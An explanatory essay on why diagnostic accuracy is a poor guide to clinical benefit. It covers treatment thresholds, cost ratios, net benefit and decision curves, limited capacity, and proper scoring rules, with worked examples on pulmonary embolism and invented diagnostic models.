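# Why accuracy is not a doctor's whole goal, and what that means for AI trained to be accurate

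## Diagnosis as a step towards a decision

A medical diagnosis is a judgement about which disease, if any, accounts for a patient's symptoms. Doctors reach it by taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests. They use it mainly to decide what to do next, such as prescribing a drug, operating, ordering another test or sending the patient home. The idea that a computer might help is old. *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) drew on symbolic logic, probability and value theory, which deals with how good or bad the possible results are.

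Machines have since become very good at the part that concerns probability. Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia, writes in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that OpenAI's o1, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, got 78% of a set of difficult published cases right and did better than experienced doctors on real emergency patients. Parsons adds that a correct diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job, and the other half is deciding what to do about it. Whether skill at diagnosing leads to better care depends on things that a count of right answers leaves out, starting with how bad each kind of mistake is.

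### A 6% chance of a clot

Suppose a woman of 58 comes to an emergency department at night with chest pain, and her doctor worries about a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. After the history, the examination and a blood test, a diagnostic AI correctly puts the probability of a clot at 6%. That figure is realistic. The Japanese study *New d-dimer threshold for Japanese patients with suspected pulmonary embolism* found clots in 24 of 395 emergency patients (6.1%), and *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* (Roy, Moumneh and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at around 5% in the most recent trials.

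Normally she would now have a CT scan, since doctors generally stop looking only once the probability is below about 1.8%, according to *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds*. But the scanner is out of order until morning, so the doctor must choose between waiting and starting an anticoagulant, a drug that keeps clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely.

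Both treating and not treating carry risks. Roy and colleagues report that, without treatment, about half of these clots recur within three months, and one in ten of those that cause symptoms is fatal. Among patients who start an anticoagulant after a clot, 1.6% have a major bleed within three months and 0.2% die of one, though newer drugs have made severe bleeding rarer.

To decide whether to treat, the doctor needs a loss as well as the 6% probability of a clot. A loss is a number for how bad each combination of action and true state is. (Economists usually use its negative, utility, so a loss of 20 is a utility of −20.) Suppose a needless anticoagulant has a loss of 1, a missed clot, which is 20 times as bad, has a loss of 20, and either correct choice has a loss of 0. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 and treating has an expected loss of 0.94 × 1 = 0.94, so the doctor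 should treat.

Now suppose that the same woman had a bleeding ulcer last month. A needless anticoagulant would be more harmful to her, so leaving a clot untreated is now only, say, 10 times as bad as giving an anticoagulant needlessly. In units of one needless anticoagulant, waiting has an expected loss of 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, against 0.94 for treating, so the doctor should wait. The probability of a clot is still 6%, but the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating has the lower expected loss, has risen.

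These ratios are made up, and few doctors would write one down. But the doctor's decision still implies one, because treating at a 6% chance of a clot is reasonable only if a missed clot is at least about 16 times as bad as a needless anticoagulant.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A yes-or-no diagnosis can turn out in four ways. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women and flagged everyone at 10% or above as high risk.

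| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 434 of 894, or 49%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all cases where the stated diagnosis matches the reference label, the answer the testers count as correct. ADNEX matched it in 710 of 894 cases, or 79%.

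Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. When a disease is rare, it can therefore rank a program that never finds the disease above a test that usually does. If 60 of 1,000 women like the one with chest pain have a clot, a program that always answers "no clot" is right 940 times, so its accuracy is 94% and its sensitivity is zero. Chooi and colleagues, cited in *The Potential Effect on the Number of Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiography*, put the CT scan's sensitivity between 96% and 100% and its specificity between 89% and 98%. At the bottom of both ranges, the scan finds 58 of the 60 clots and raises 103 false alarms, so it is right 895 times and its accuracy is 89.5%.

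So the program that never finds a clot is more accurate than the scan. But if a missed clot is 20 times as bad as a needless anticoagulant, the program's total loss is 60 × 20 = 1,200, against 2 × 20 + 103 = 143 for the scan. The program has the lower loss only if the two errors are about equally bad (60 against 105). Accuracy is a sensible measure for someone who holds that view, but few doctors, if any, do.

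Many programs give a probability instead of a yes or no, which adds two properties to check, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an AI is well calibrated, about six in a hundred of the patients it puts at 6% will have a clot. ADNEX was not well calibrated in this sense, as the 894 women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Discrimination is the ability to give sick patients higher probabilities than healthy ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off for flagging patients changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. ADNEX scored 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

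A model can discriminate well between patients with and without a disease and still lead to terrible advice. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the area under the curve unchanged, but would put even a woman almost certain to have cancer below the cut-off for advanced surgery.

None of these numbers measures clinical utility, which is how much patients benefit, net of harm, when someone acts on a diagnosis or prediction. For example, *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for test developers, notes that a test can be highly sensitive for a disease that has no effective treatment. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* cites an analysis of a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, which found that estimates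 of accuracy were a poor guide to a test's clinical utility. More surprisingly, the analysis found no correlation between a test's effect on what doctors did next and its effect on how patients fared.

### How developers train and grade a diagnostic AI

A diagnostic AI starts as a program with a great many adjustable settings. Developers give it a case, compare its answer with the reference label (such as a pathologist's reading or the final diagnosis in a published case report), and adjust the settings to make a match more likely. They repeat this with many cases, then test the program on new ones and report how often its answers match the labels.

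Recent systems are more elaborate, but they are still trained to produce the correct diagnosis. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called DiagAgent by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out courses of action and receives a numerical reward. DiagAgent ordered examinations for simulated patients and then gave a final diagnosis. Its reward was a weighted sum of scores for diagnosing accurately, ordering relevant examinations and taking few turns. In complete consultations on cases from sources outside its training data, it reached 64% accuracy, compared with 60% for Claude-4-Sonnet, a general-purpose model.

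Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) worried that a model could reach the right diagnosis without investigating the case, so in *TrustMed-RL* they made the reward depend on both. In cases with medical images, a correct diagnosis earns 0.10 plus 0.90 times the square root of the share of specialist reports the model has obtained. It earns 0.55 with a quarter of the reports and 1 with all of them. They judged correctness by the same procedure in training and evaluation. In evaluation, the model was right in 37.1% of 2,500 cases, most of them presumably hard, since the benchmark consists of rare diseases.

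Both teams therefore reward more than a bare match, but their diagnosis rewards include no term for the harm a wrong answer would do. A model loses the same reward for missing a heart attack as for missing a harmless rash.

The pattern goes well beyond these two systems. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, examined the training data of medical models released since 2023. Only small models that learn from sequences of events in health records had trained on what happened to real patients after treatment. The language models had learned about treatment from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Kaul and Khurshid note that human doctors, by contrast, spend years of residency watching what treatments do to people. Among 4,609 published clinical evaluations of language models, the paper found only 16 reusable benchmarks that concern treatment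 and use real outcomes as the standard.

Few AI devices already on the market seem to have been tested for their effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of the trials the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and in three it was something patients would care about, such as death or major illness. The search relied on links in FDA documents and on automated queries, so it probably missed some trials, but hardly enough to change the overall result. Often the public cannot even check how well a device's output matches the labels. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk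 Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 691 devices and found sensitivity reported in 24% of them, accuracy in 5% and patient outcomes in under 1%.

### The argument in premises

The case for doubting that a more accurate AI will mean better care runs like this:

1. Doctors aim at outcomes that are good by the patient's own lights.
2. Outcomes depend on actions, so a diagnosis does good through what doctor and patient do with it.
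3. The same probability of disease warrants different actions under different losses.
4. Developers train diagnostic AI to match reference labels and grade it on how often it does.
5. Therefore greater accuracy need not mean better care.

The conclusion is modest. An AI that misses fewer clots and also raises fewer false alarms is better however we weigh the two errors, provided that the labels mark disease worth treating. But a more accurate AI may not be better if it reduces one kind of error and increases the other, or if the label marks something that does not matter to the patient. People who evaluate medical software largely agree on this. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out multi-step medical tasks, states: "Predictive accuracy alone does not establish clinical utility." It is still an open question how wide the gap between accuracy and clinical utility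 is in practice, and whether anything can close it. Answering that requires a closer look at each premise.

Premise 1, that doctors aim at what the patient considers good, is partly an ideal. A doctor may not know the patient's preferences, and the patient may not have settled them. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed clot may also weigh the outcomes differently from the patient, as may a hospital or insurer with a budget.

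Premise 2, that diagnosis affects outcomes through action, has an obvious exception, because a diagnosis can comfort or frighten someone without changing the treatment. Otherwise, a test is worth having only if some result would change what the doctor does, as *DECIDE-Lab*, a mathematical framework for choosing laboratory tests, spells out. Two issues complicate premise 2. One is overdiagnosis, the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. The other is treatment effects, because knowing who is likely to do badly is different from knowing whom a drug would help.

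The cost ratio and the treatment threshold let one calculate how the same probability can lead to different actions (premise 3). The ratio may vary with each patient's preferences, but in much current software the patient has no say in it. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program recommends follow-up whenever the probability passes a cut-off, often one that programmers have chosen, and the doctor sees only the recommendation.

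How much follows from training on labels (premise 4) depends on what the developers reward. They get more information from a label by using a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability, than by counting right answers. Language models complicate the premise further because they may learn ways of weighing errors from their training text and later training, whatever the labels contain.

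Someone could also grant all four premises and still argue that the AI should report honest probabilities and let the doctor and patient supply the losses. That works if they can do so under time pressure, with a number like 6% in front of them. If they can't, the AI would have to work with an unstated loss, one that guides or should guide their decisions although nobody has written it down. Inverse decision theory is the attempt to infer such a loss from the choices people make under uncertainty. For example, an observer who saw the doctor start the anticoagulant at 6% could infer that the doctor considers wrongly withholding the drug at least about 16 times as bad as giving it unnecessarily.

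## Unequal error costs and the treatment threshold

The figure of 16 comes from a short formula that the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. The formula uses a judgment of how bad each error is to calculate the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) goes through the derivation of the treatment threshold. The doctor either treats or doesn't, and the patient either has the disease or doesn't, so there are four possible results, each with its own utility. The benefit of treatment, B, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, after allowing for side effects. The harm, H, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it.

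If the probability of disease is p, treating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. It is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the treatment threshold, t, the two sides are equal. Then t × B = H − t × H, so t × (H + B) = H, and

t = H / (H + B)

A missed case forgoes B and a false alarm causes H, so the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, is B/H. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + cost ratio). The woman with chest pain has a 6% chance of a clot. If a missed clot is 19 times as bad as a needless anticoagulant, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the doctor should treat her. If it is only 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the doctor should wait. A doctor who is exactly undecided at 6% has a cost ratio of 0.94/0.06, or about 16, as in the earlier example.

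B depends on the treatment as well as the disease. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect as serious as a heart attack. The benefit equals the harm for someone at 10% risk of a heart attack, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the two would be equal at 5% risk.

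Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the same calculation to real data, for patients who have finished 6 to 12 months of treatment for a clot and must decide whether to stay on an anticoagulant. In the EINSTEIN trial, 7.1% of such patients had another clot on placebo and 1.3% on the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, a reduction of 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, continuing makes sense when the risk of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. But most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%, and some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. So patients' preferences alone can change the threshold about twentyfold.

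It is easy to misuse the formula by counting the same risk twice. If "disease" here means having another clot, the benefit calculation must not also include the 7.1% risk of another clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this mistake gives a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends and hardly any doctor would follow.

Pauker and Kassirer later added thresholds for ordering tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). But few doctors calculate thresholds. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they usually weigh harm and benefit by intuition. They may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

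### Two models and 1,000 patients

Suppose that two AI models examine the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98% | 85% |
| Sick patients flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Sick patients missed | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 18 | 135 |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Model A is 8 percentage points more accurate than Model B. But if one type of error is 19 times as bad as the other, A's errors have a total loss of 40 × 19 + 18 = 778, against 5 × 19 + 135 = 230 for B's.

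Model B catches 35 cases that A misses but raises 117 more false alarms, or about 3.3 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. So B is the better model for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better for everyone else.

Some people are right to prefer A, because a false alarm can be the worse mistake. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived to discharge. If doctors had limited those patients' treatment because of the prediction, some might have died because of a false alarm. The paper therefore warns against using the model's cut-off to decide when to limit treatment.

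### Net benefit and decision curves

Adding up losses is enough when everyone agrees on the cost ratio. To compare models over a range of ratios, medical statisticians commonly use net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the treatment threshold. The last term, t / (1 − t), is the odds of the threshold. It equals H/B, or 1 divided by the cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate that converts false positives into true positives. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so the harm of nine needless treatments cancels out the benefit of finding one case.

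At a threshold of 5%, Model B's 95 true positives minus 1/19 of its 135 false positives give 87.9 per 1,000 patients, or a net benefit of 0.088. This is equivalent to finding 88 of the 100 sick patients with no false alarms. A model should also be compared with two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients for both models and both policies.

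| Threshold (cost ratio) | Model A | Model B | Treat all | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (19) | 59.1 | 87.9 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 10% (9) | 58.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% (2.3) | 52.3 | 37.1 | −285.7 | 0 |
| 50% (1) | 42.0 | −40.0 | −800.0 | 0 |

The bottom row ranks the four policies as accuracy does. Treating no one is right 900 times in 1,000, A 942 times and B 860 times, which gives the differences of 42 and −40 in the table. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy is net benefit in the special case where both errors do equal harm. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure, reported in more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers.

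Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a method that took account of clinical consequences but needed only the data on which a model was tested. A full decision analysis also needs outside figures for costs and preferences. In the cohort, the decision curves show that treating everyone is best at thresholds below 0.65%, Model B from there to 23%, Model A from 23% to 77%, and treating no one above that. (A and B answer only yes or no. If a model gives probabilities, its cut-off moves with the threshold, so the numbers of true and false positives change along the curve too.)

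Researchers have adopted decision curves unevenly. The review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that most studies of machine-learning models in cardiac surgery still don't include them. In studies that did, such as a comparison on a large national database, the models' gain in net benefit over the established risk score was modest.

Computer scientists have a similar plot, the cost curve, which shows loss instead of benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues compared decision curves with a type of cost curve called the Brier curve in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. Both curves have the same horizontal axis and rely on calibrated probabilities. At any single threshold, the same model does best on both.

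Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree when comparing one threshold with another, because they use different units. A decision curve fixes the cost of a missed case at 1 and lets the cost of a false alarm rise with the threshold. A Brier curve makes the two costs add up to 2 at every threshold. Model A therefore looks better at a threshold of 5% than at 50% on the decision curve, where its net benefit is higher (59.1 against 42.0), but worse on the Brier curve, where its loss is also higher (0.078 against 0.058).

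Neither convention necessarily fits real medical decisions. Millard and colleagues give the example of prostate biopsies, where a higher threshold may suit older men because they have fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer and are more likely to have complications. The harm from a missed cancer and the harm from an unnecessary biopsy both change with age, and there is no particular reason why their sum should stay the same. Any single score for many thresholds, such as a scoring rule, must weight those thresholds somehow.

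### Who chooses the range of thresholds?

A decision curve can help someone choose a model only if they know which thresholds matter. In an example about prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues stop the plot at 20% because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. That limit is sensible, but it rests on their judgement. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, goes further and says that the values of a true and a false positive are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

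Experts disagree about where to set the treatment threshold. Some women at raised risk of breast cancer take tamoxifen to prevent it. Flores and colleagues found recommended thresholds for the drug of 1.66%, 2% and 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of about 59, 49 and 32. They then compared four models for predicting breast cancer. The one they had adjusted to work at a threshold of 2% came last on two standard scores that average over all thresholds, but first at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%.

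Researchers can also choose the range in a way that flatters their model. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, on an eye disease caused by diabetes, defines the reasonable thresholds as those between the points where the model's curve crosses the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. In the invented cohort, this method gives a range of 4.3% to 77% for Model A and 0.65% to 41% for Model B. The patients, disease and treatment are the same for both, so the range depends on the model, not on what patients or doctors want.

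The objection is sound, but it isn't a reason to return to accuracy, which also assumes a cost ratio, of 1. Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can use a model without some threshold. If a model estimates a man's risk of cancer at 40%, the estimate can't help anyone decide about a biopsy unless they know whether 40% is high or low.

A rough guess is often good enough, too. Someone choosing between A and B only has to judge whether the cost ratio is above or below 3.3. If the plausible thresholds run from 5% to 20%, B is better across the whole range. The guess has to be more precise if the curves cross inside the range. For instance, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a range of 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or taking more tissue. Those thresholds correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 2.3,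 which include 3.3, so the range would not settle the choice between models like A and B.

### When a more accurate AI is better at every cost ratio

The case for accuracy is stronger than the comparison of A and B suggests. If an AI's ROC curve lies above the doctor's everywhere, then for any cut-off the doctor might choose, the AI has one that raises the same number of false alarms and misses fewer cases. The AI can therefore achieve a lower loss at every cost ratio, and we can say so without knowing anyone's values. Millard and colleagues describe the equivalent result for cost curves.

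This is a good reason to want better diagnostic AI, but someone still has to set the cut-off. Suppose a doctor can use either a strict cut-off, which finds 60 of the cohort's cases with 18 false alarms (like Model A), or a lenient one, which finds 95 with 135 false alarms (like Model B). An AI beats the doctor at both, finding 70 cases with the same 18 false alarms or 97 with the same 135. At a cost ratio of 19, both should use the lenient cut-off, which gives the AI a loss of 192 and the doctor 230. But the AI is more accurate at the strict cut-off (95.2% instead of 86.2%). If its developers choose that cut-off for accuracy, its loss is 588, more than twice the doctor's 230.

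If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the best cut-off is the treatment threshold itself, which can be worked out from the cost ratio. If they aren't, that cut-off can be wrong even when the model ranks patients well. A later paper, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, recounts a study in which Nam and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The model with the larger area under the ROC curve (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so comparing the areas was not enough to decide which model doctors should use. Recalibrating a model can often solve the problem. To show how much there is to gain from it, Millard and colleagues suggest plotting the net benefit a model achieves at each threshold alongside the highest net benefit its ROC curve allows.

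People also set cut-offs for convenience. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* observes that guidelines often use round numbers because they are easy to remember, and that this exposes some patients to avoidable risk.

It is hard to show that an AI's curve lies above a doctor's, because a doctor who answers yes or no to a set of test cases provides only one point. If the AI's curve passes above and to the left of that point, the AI can improve on those answers however the two kinds of error are weighted. But the doctor might have answered differently on learning that a patient had a bleeding ulcer last month, and the test does not measure how well the doctor makes such adjustments. A larger area under the AI's curve is not enough either, because the two curves can cross, and then the better choice depends on how the errors are weighted.

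### When there are too few beds

We have assumed so far that treating one patient takes nothing away from another. That is roughly true of anticoagulant tablets but not of CT scans or intensive care beds.

Suppose the hospital can treat only 50 of the 1,000 patients and picks them at random from those the model flags. Model A flags 78 patients, of whom 60 are sick, so about 38 of the 50 places go to sick patients. Model B flags 230, of whom 95 are sick, so only about 21 places go to sick patients. A is now better at every cost ratio, because as long as the hospital fills exactly 50 places, each extra sick patient it treats means one fewer healthy patient treated. Flores and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed number of places, net benefit ranks models in the same order as the share of chosen patients who are sick. At a cost ratio of 19, B overtakes A again only when the hospital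 has about 155 places.

In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers use "realized net benefit" to mean the net benefit that remains when capacity is limited. In their case studies, a limit such as three free intensive care beds reduced the net benefit of a hypothetical model for admitting patients. The hospital could recover some of it by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, though each false positive in a converted bed then carried a larger penalty.

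If the model gives probabilities, choosing among flagged patients at random wastes information that the hospital could use to start with those at highest risk. New York's guidelines for rationing ventilators in a flu pandemic rank patients by a score for organ failure. But the patients at highest risk don't always gain the most. If a monitored bed would lower one patient's risk of dying from 90% to 85% and another's from 40% to 10%, the second patient's risk would fall by six times as much.

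Sarvet, Laurendeau and Stensrud (2024), in *Optimal regimes with limited resources*, review the standard solution, which is to treat the patients with the largest expected gain until the supply runs out or nobody else would benefit. The cut-off then depends on who else is waiting. If the scanner in the woman's hospital were working but had few free slots, she might have to wait for a scan she would have had on a quieter night, even with the same 6% chance of a clot and the same preferences. Sarvet and colleagues add that scarcity makes it harder to learn from past cases, because the usual statistical methods treat patients as independent, when in fact a bed occupied by one patient is unavailable to another.

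Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used simulations to compare allocating care by predicted risk with allocating it by expected benefit. In each run, 500 emergency patients competed for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, and the predictive model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. One policy gave places to patients whose predicted risk exceeded a fixed threshold, until the places ran out. Another gave them to the patients with the largest expected benefit, calculated as the reduction in their risk of getting worse multiplied by a weight for severity. Over 100 runs, the benefit policy achieved 18–25% more total utility than the risk policy and 45–60% more than random allocation. Its lead over the risk policy grew as places became scarcer.

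We can learn little about real hospitals from the size of that lead. The patients were synthetic, and the winning policy selected them by much the same quantity Ferzana used to score the results, which gave it a built-in advantage. A real hospital would have to estimate how much a bed helps each patient, which is harder than estimating how likely the patient is to get worse. But the two policies' predictions were equally accurate, so none of the difference in benefit came from accuracy.

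## What scoring rules reward

The calculations so far all began with a probability, such as the woman's 6% chance of a clot, and assumed that the AI reports it honestly. Counting right answers doesn't reward honest probabilities, because "no clot" earns the same mark whether the chance of a clot is 6% or 0.1%. Developers who want honest probabilities can grade them with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a loss.

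### Why honesty has the lowest expected loss

Let q be the stated probability of disease, and let y be 1 if the patient turns out to have the disease and 0 if not. The two most common scoring rules are:

Brier score = (y − q)²

log score = −ln q if y = 1, and −ln(1 − q) if y = 0

Lower is better for both scores. If the AI gives the woman a 6% chance of a clot and she has none, its Brier score is 0.0036 and its log score is 0.06. If she has one, the scores are 0.88 and 2.8.

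A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a lower loss than by reporting the true probability, p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. It takes two lines to show this for the Brier score:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term, (q − p)², is the excess loss, and it is zero only when q = p. The forecaster can't change the last term, p(1 − p), which is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast.

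Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the loss were the distance between y and q. With a true probability of 6%, an honest forecaster would expect a loss of 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, but one who reported zero would expect only 0.06. An AI trained on this rule would learn to report zero whenever the probability was below 50%. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives the example of a ball drawn from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Under the distance rule, someone who gives each colour a probability of zero has a lower total loss than someone who gives each a third, whichever ball is drawn.

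Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and discrimination. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100, for example, would make the Brier score much worse. An AI that gave every emergency patient a 6% chance of a clot would be perfectly calibrated if 6% of them had one, but it would score worse than an equally calibrated AI that could also distinguish patients with clots from those without.

### Which decisions a scoring rule counts

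A doctor who treats whenever the stated probability is above the treatment threshold, t, can make two kinds of error. Let a missed case have a loss of 1 − t and a false alarm a loss of t, which gives the same cost ratio as before, (1 − t)/t. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these losses over all possible thresholds:

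loss(q, y) = ∫ w(t) × L(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here L(t) is the loss from acting on the forecast q at threshold t. It equals 1 − t if the patient is sick and q ≤ t. It equals t if the patient is healthy and q > t, and 0 otherwise. The weight w(t) is how much the rule counts decisions at that threshold.

For the Brier score, w(t) = 2 at every threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) evaluates the integral. If the patient is healthy, acting on the forecast causes a false alarm at every threshold below q, so the loss is the integral of 2t from 0 to q, which is q². If the patient is sick, acting on the forecast causes a miss at every threshold above q, so the loss is the integral of 2(1 − t) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)². The Brier curve described earlier plots the same losses against the threshold, so the area under it is the Brier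 score, as Millard and colleagues note.

For the log score, w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 18 at 6% and about 101 at 1%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that w(t) grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1.

Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight different decisions get. Suppose the AI gives the woman a 1% chance of a clot when the truth is 6%. Her doctor would probably stop investigating, since 1% is below the usual limit of about 1.8%. The excess Brier loss is 0.05² = 0.0025, the same as for giving 55% when the truth is 50%, which would rarely matter. Under the log score, the excess losses are 0.059 and 0.005, so the first mistake counts about 12 times as much as the second.

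Levinstein concludes that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face and how much is at stake in each. The Brier score suits someone who is equally likely to face any threshold, with the same stakes at each. The log score gives more weight to extreme thresholds, but this can be more weight than the person's decisions justify. In Levinstein's example, someone deciding how much to pay for fire insurance cares whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, but not whether it is one in a million or one in ten million.

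Researchers can also weight thresholds to suit a particular purpose. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes an asymmetric weight that reflects clinical knowledge about which thresholds matter. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on AI systems that carry out long tasks, uses weights proportional to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1), where t is the threshold. Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, while setting them to 2 and 4 puts the most weight on a threshold of 25%. With any of these weights, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

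L(t) depends only on whether q is above t, so one can estimate the score without seeing q. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) does this with yes-or-no questions about whether the hidden probability exceeds a threshold. In principle, one could test doctors the same way, even if they never put a number on their beliefs.

### Two models that divide the scoring rules

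An AI that always gave the true risk would have the lowest expected loss under every proper scoring rule. The choice of rule matters because real models make errors, and the rule's weights determine how much each error adds to the loss.

In an invented group of patients, 90% have a low true risk of disease, half of them 2% and half 8%. The other 10% have a high risk, half of them 40% and half 80%. Model L predicts the exact risk for each low-risk patient but predicts a 60% risk for every high-risk patient. Model H predicts a 5% risk for every low-risk patient but the exact risk for each high-risk patient. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the patients Model L puts at 60% have the disease, as do 5% of those Model H puts at 5%.

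| | Model L | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier loss | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |
| Excess log loss | 0.0086 | 0.0091 |
| Accuracy with a cut-off of 50% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Extra loss per 1,000 patients at a 6% threshold | 0 | 150 |
| Extra loss per 1,000 patients at a 50% threshold | 10 | 0 |

(The excess and extra losses are relative to a forecaster who knows every patient's true risk. The last two rows count in needless treatments.)

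Model H has the better Brier score and accuracy, and Model L has the better area under the ROC curve and, narrowly, the better log score. But at a treatment threshold of 6%, only Model H leads to wrong decisions. It estimates a 5% risk for the 450 patients whose actual risk is 8%, so the doctor leaves them untreated. Of these patients, 36 are sick. At this threshold, each missed case is 15.7 times as bad as a needless treatment, so the 36 missed cases are as bad as 564 needless treatments. Leaving the group untreated also avoids 414 needless treatments, so the net extra loss is equivalent to 150 needless treatments.

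Model H leads to wrong decisions only at thresholds between 2% and 8%, and Model L only between 40% and 80%. The Brier score favours Model H largely because Model L's range is much wider and every percentage point has the same weight. The choice of score can also change the ranking of real forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that the Brier and log scores ranked two forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders.

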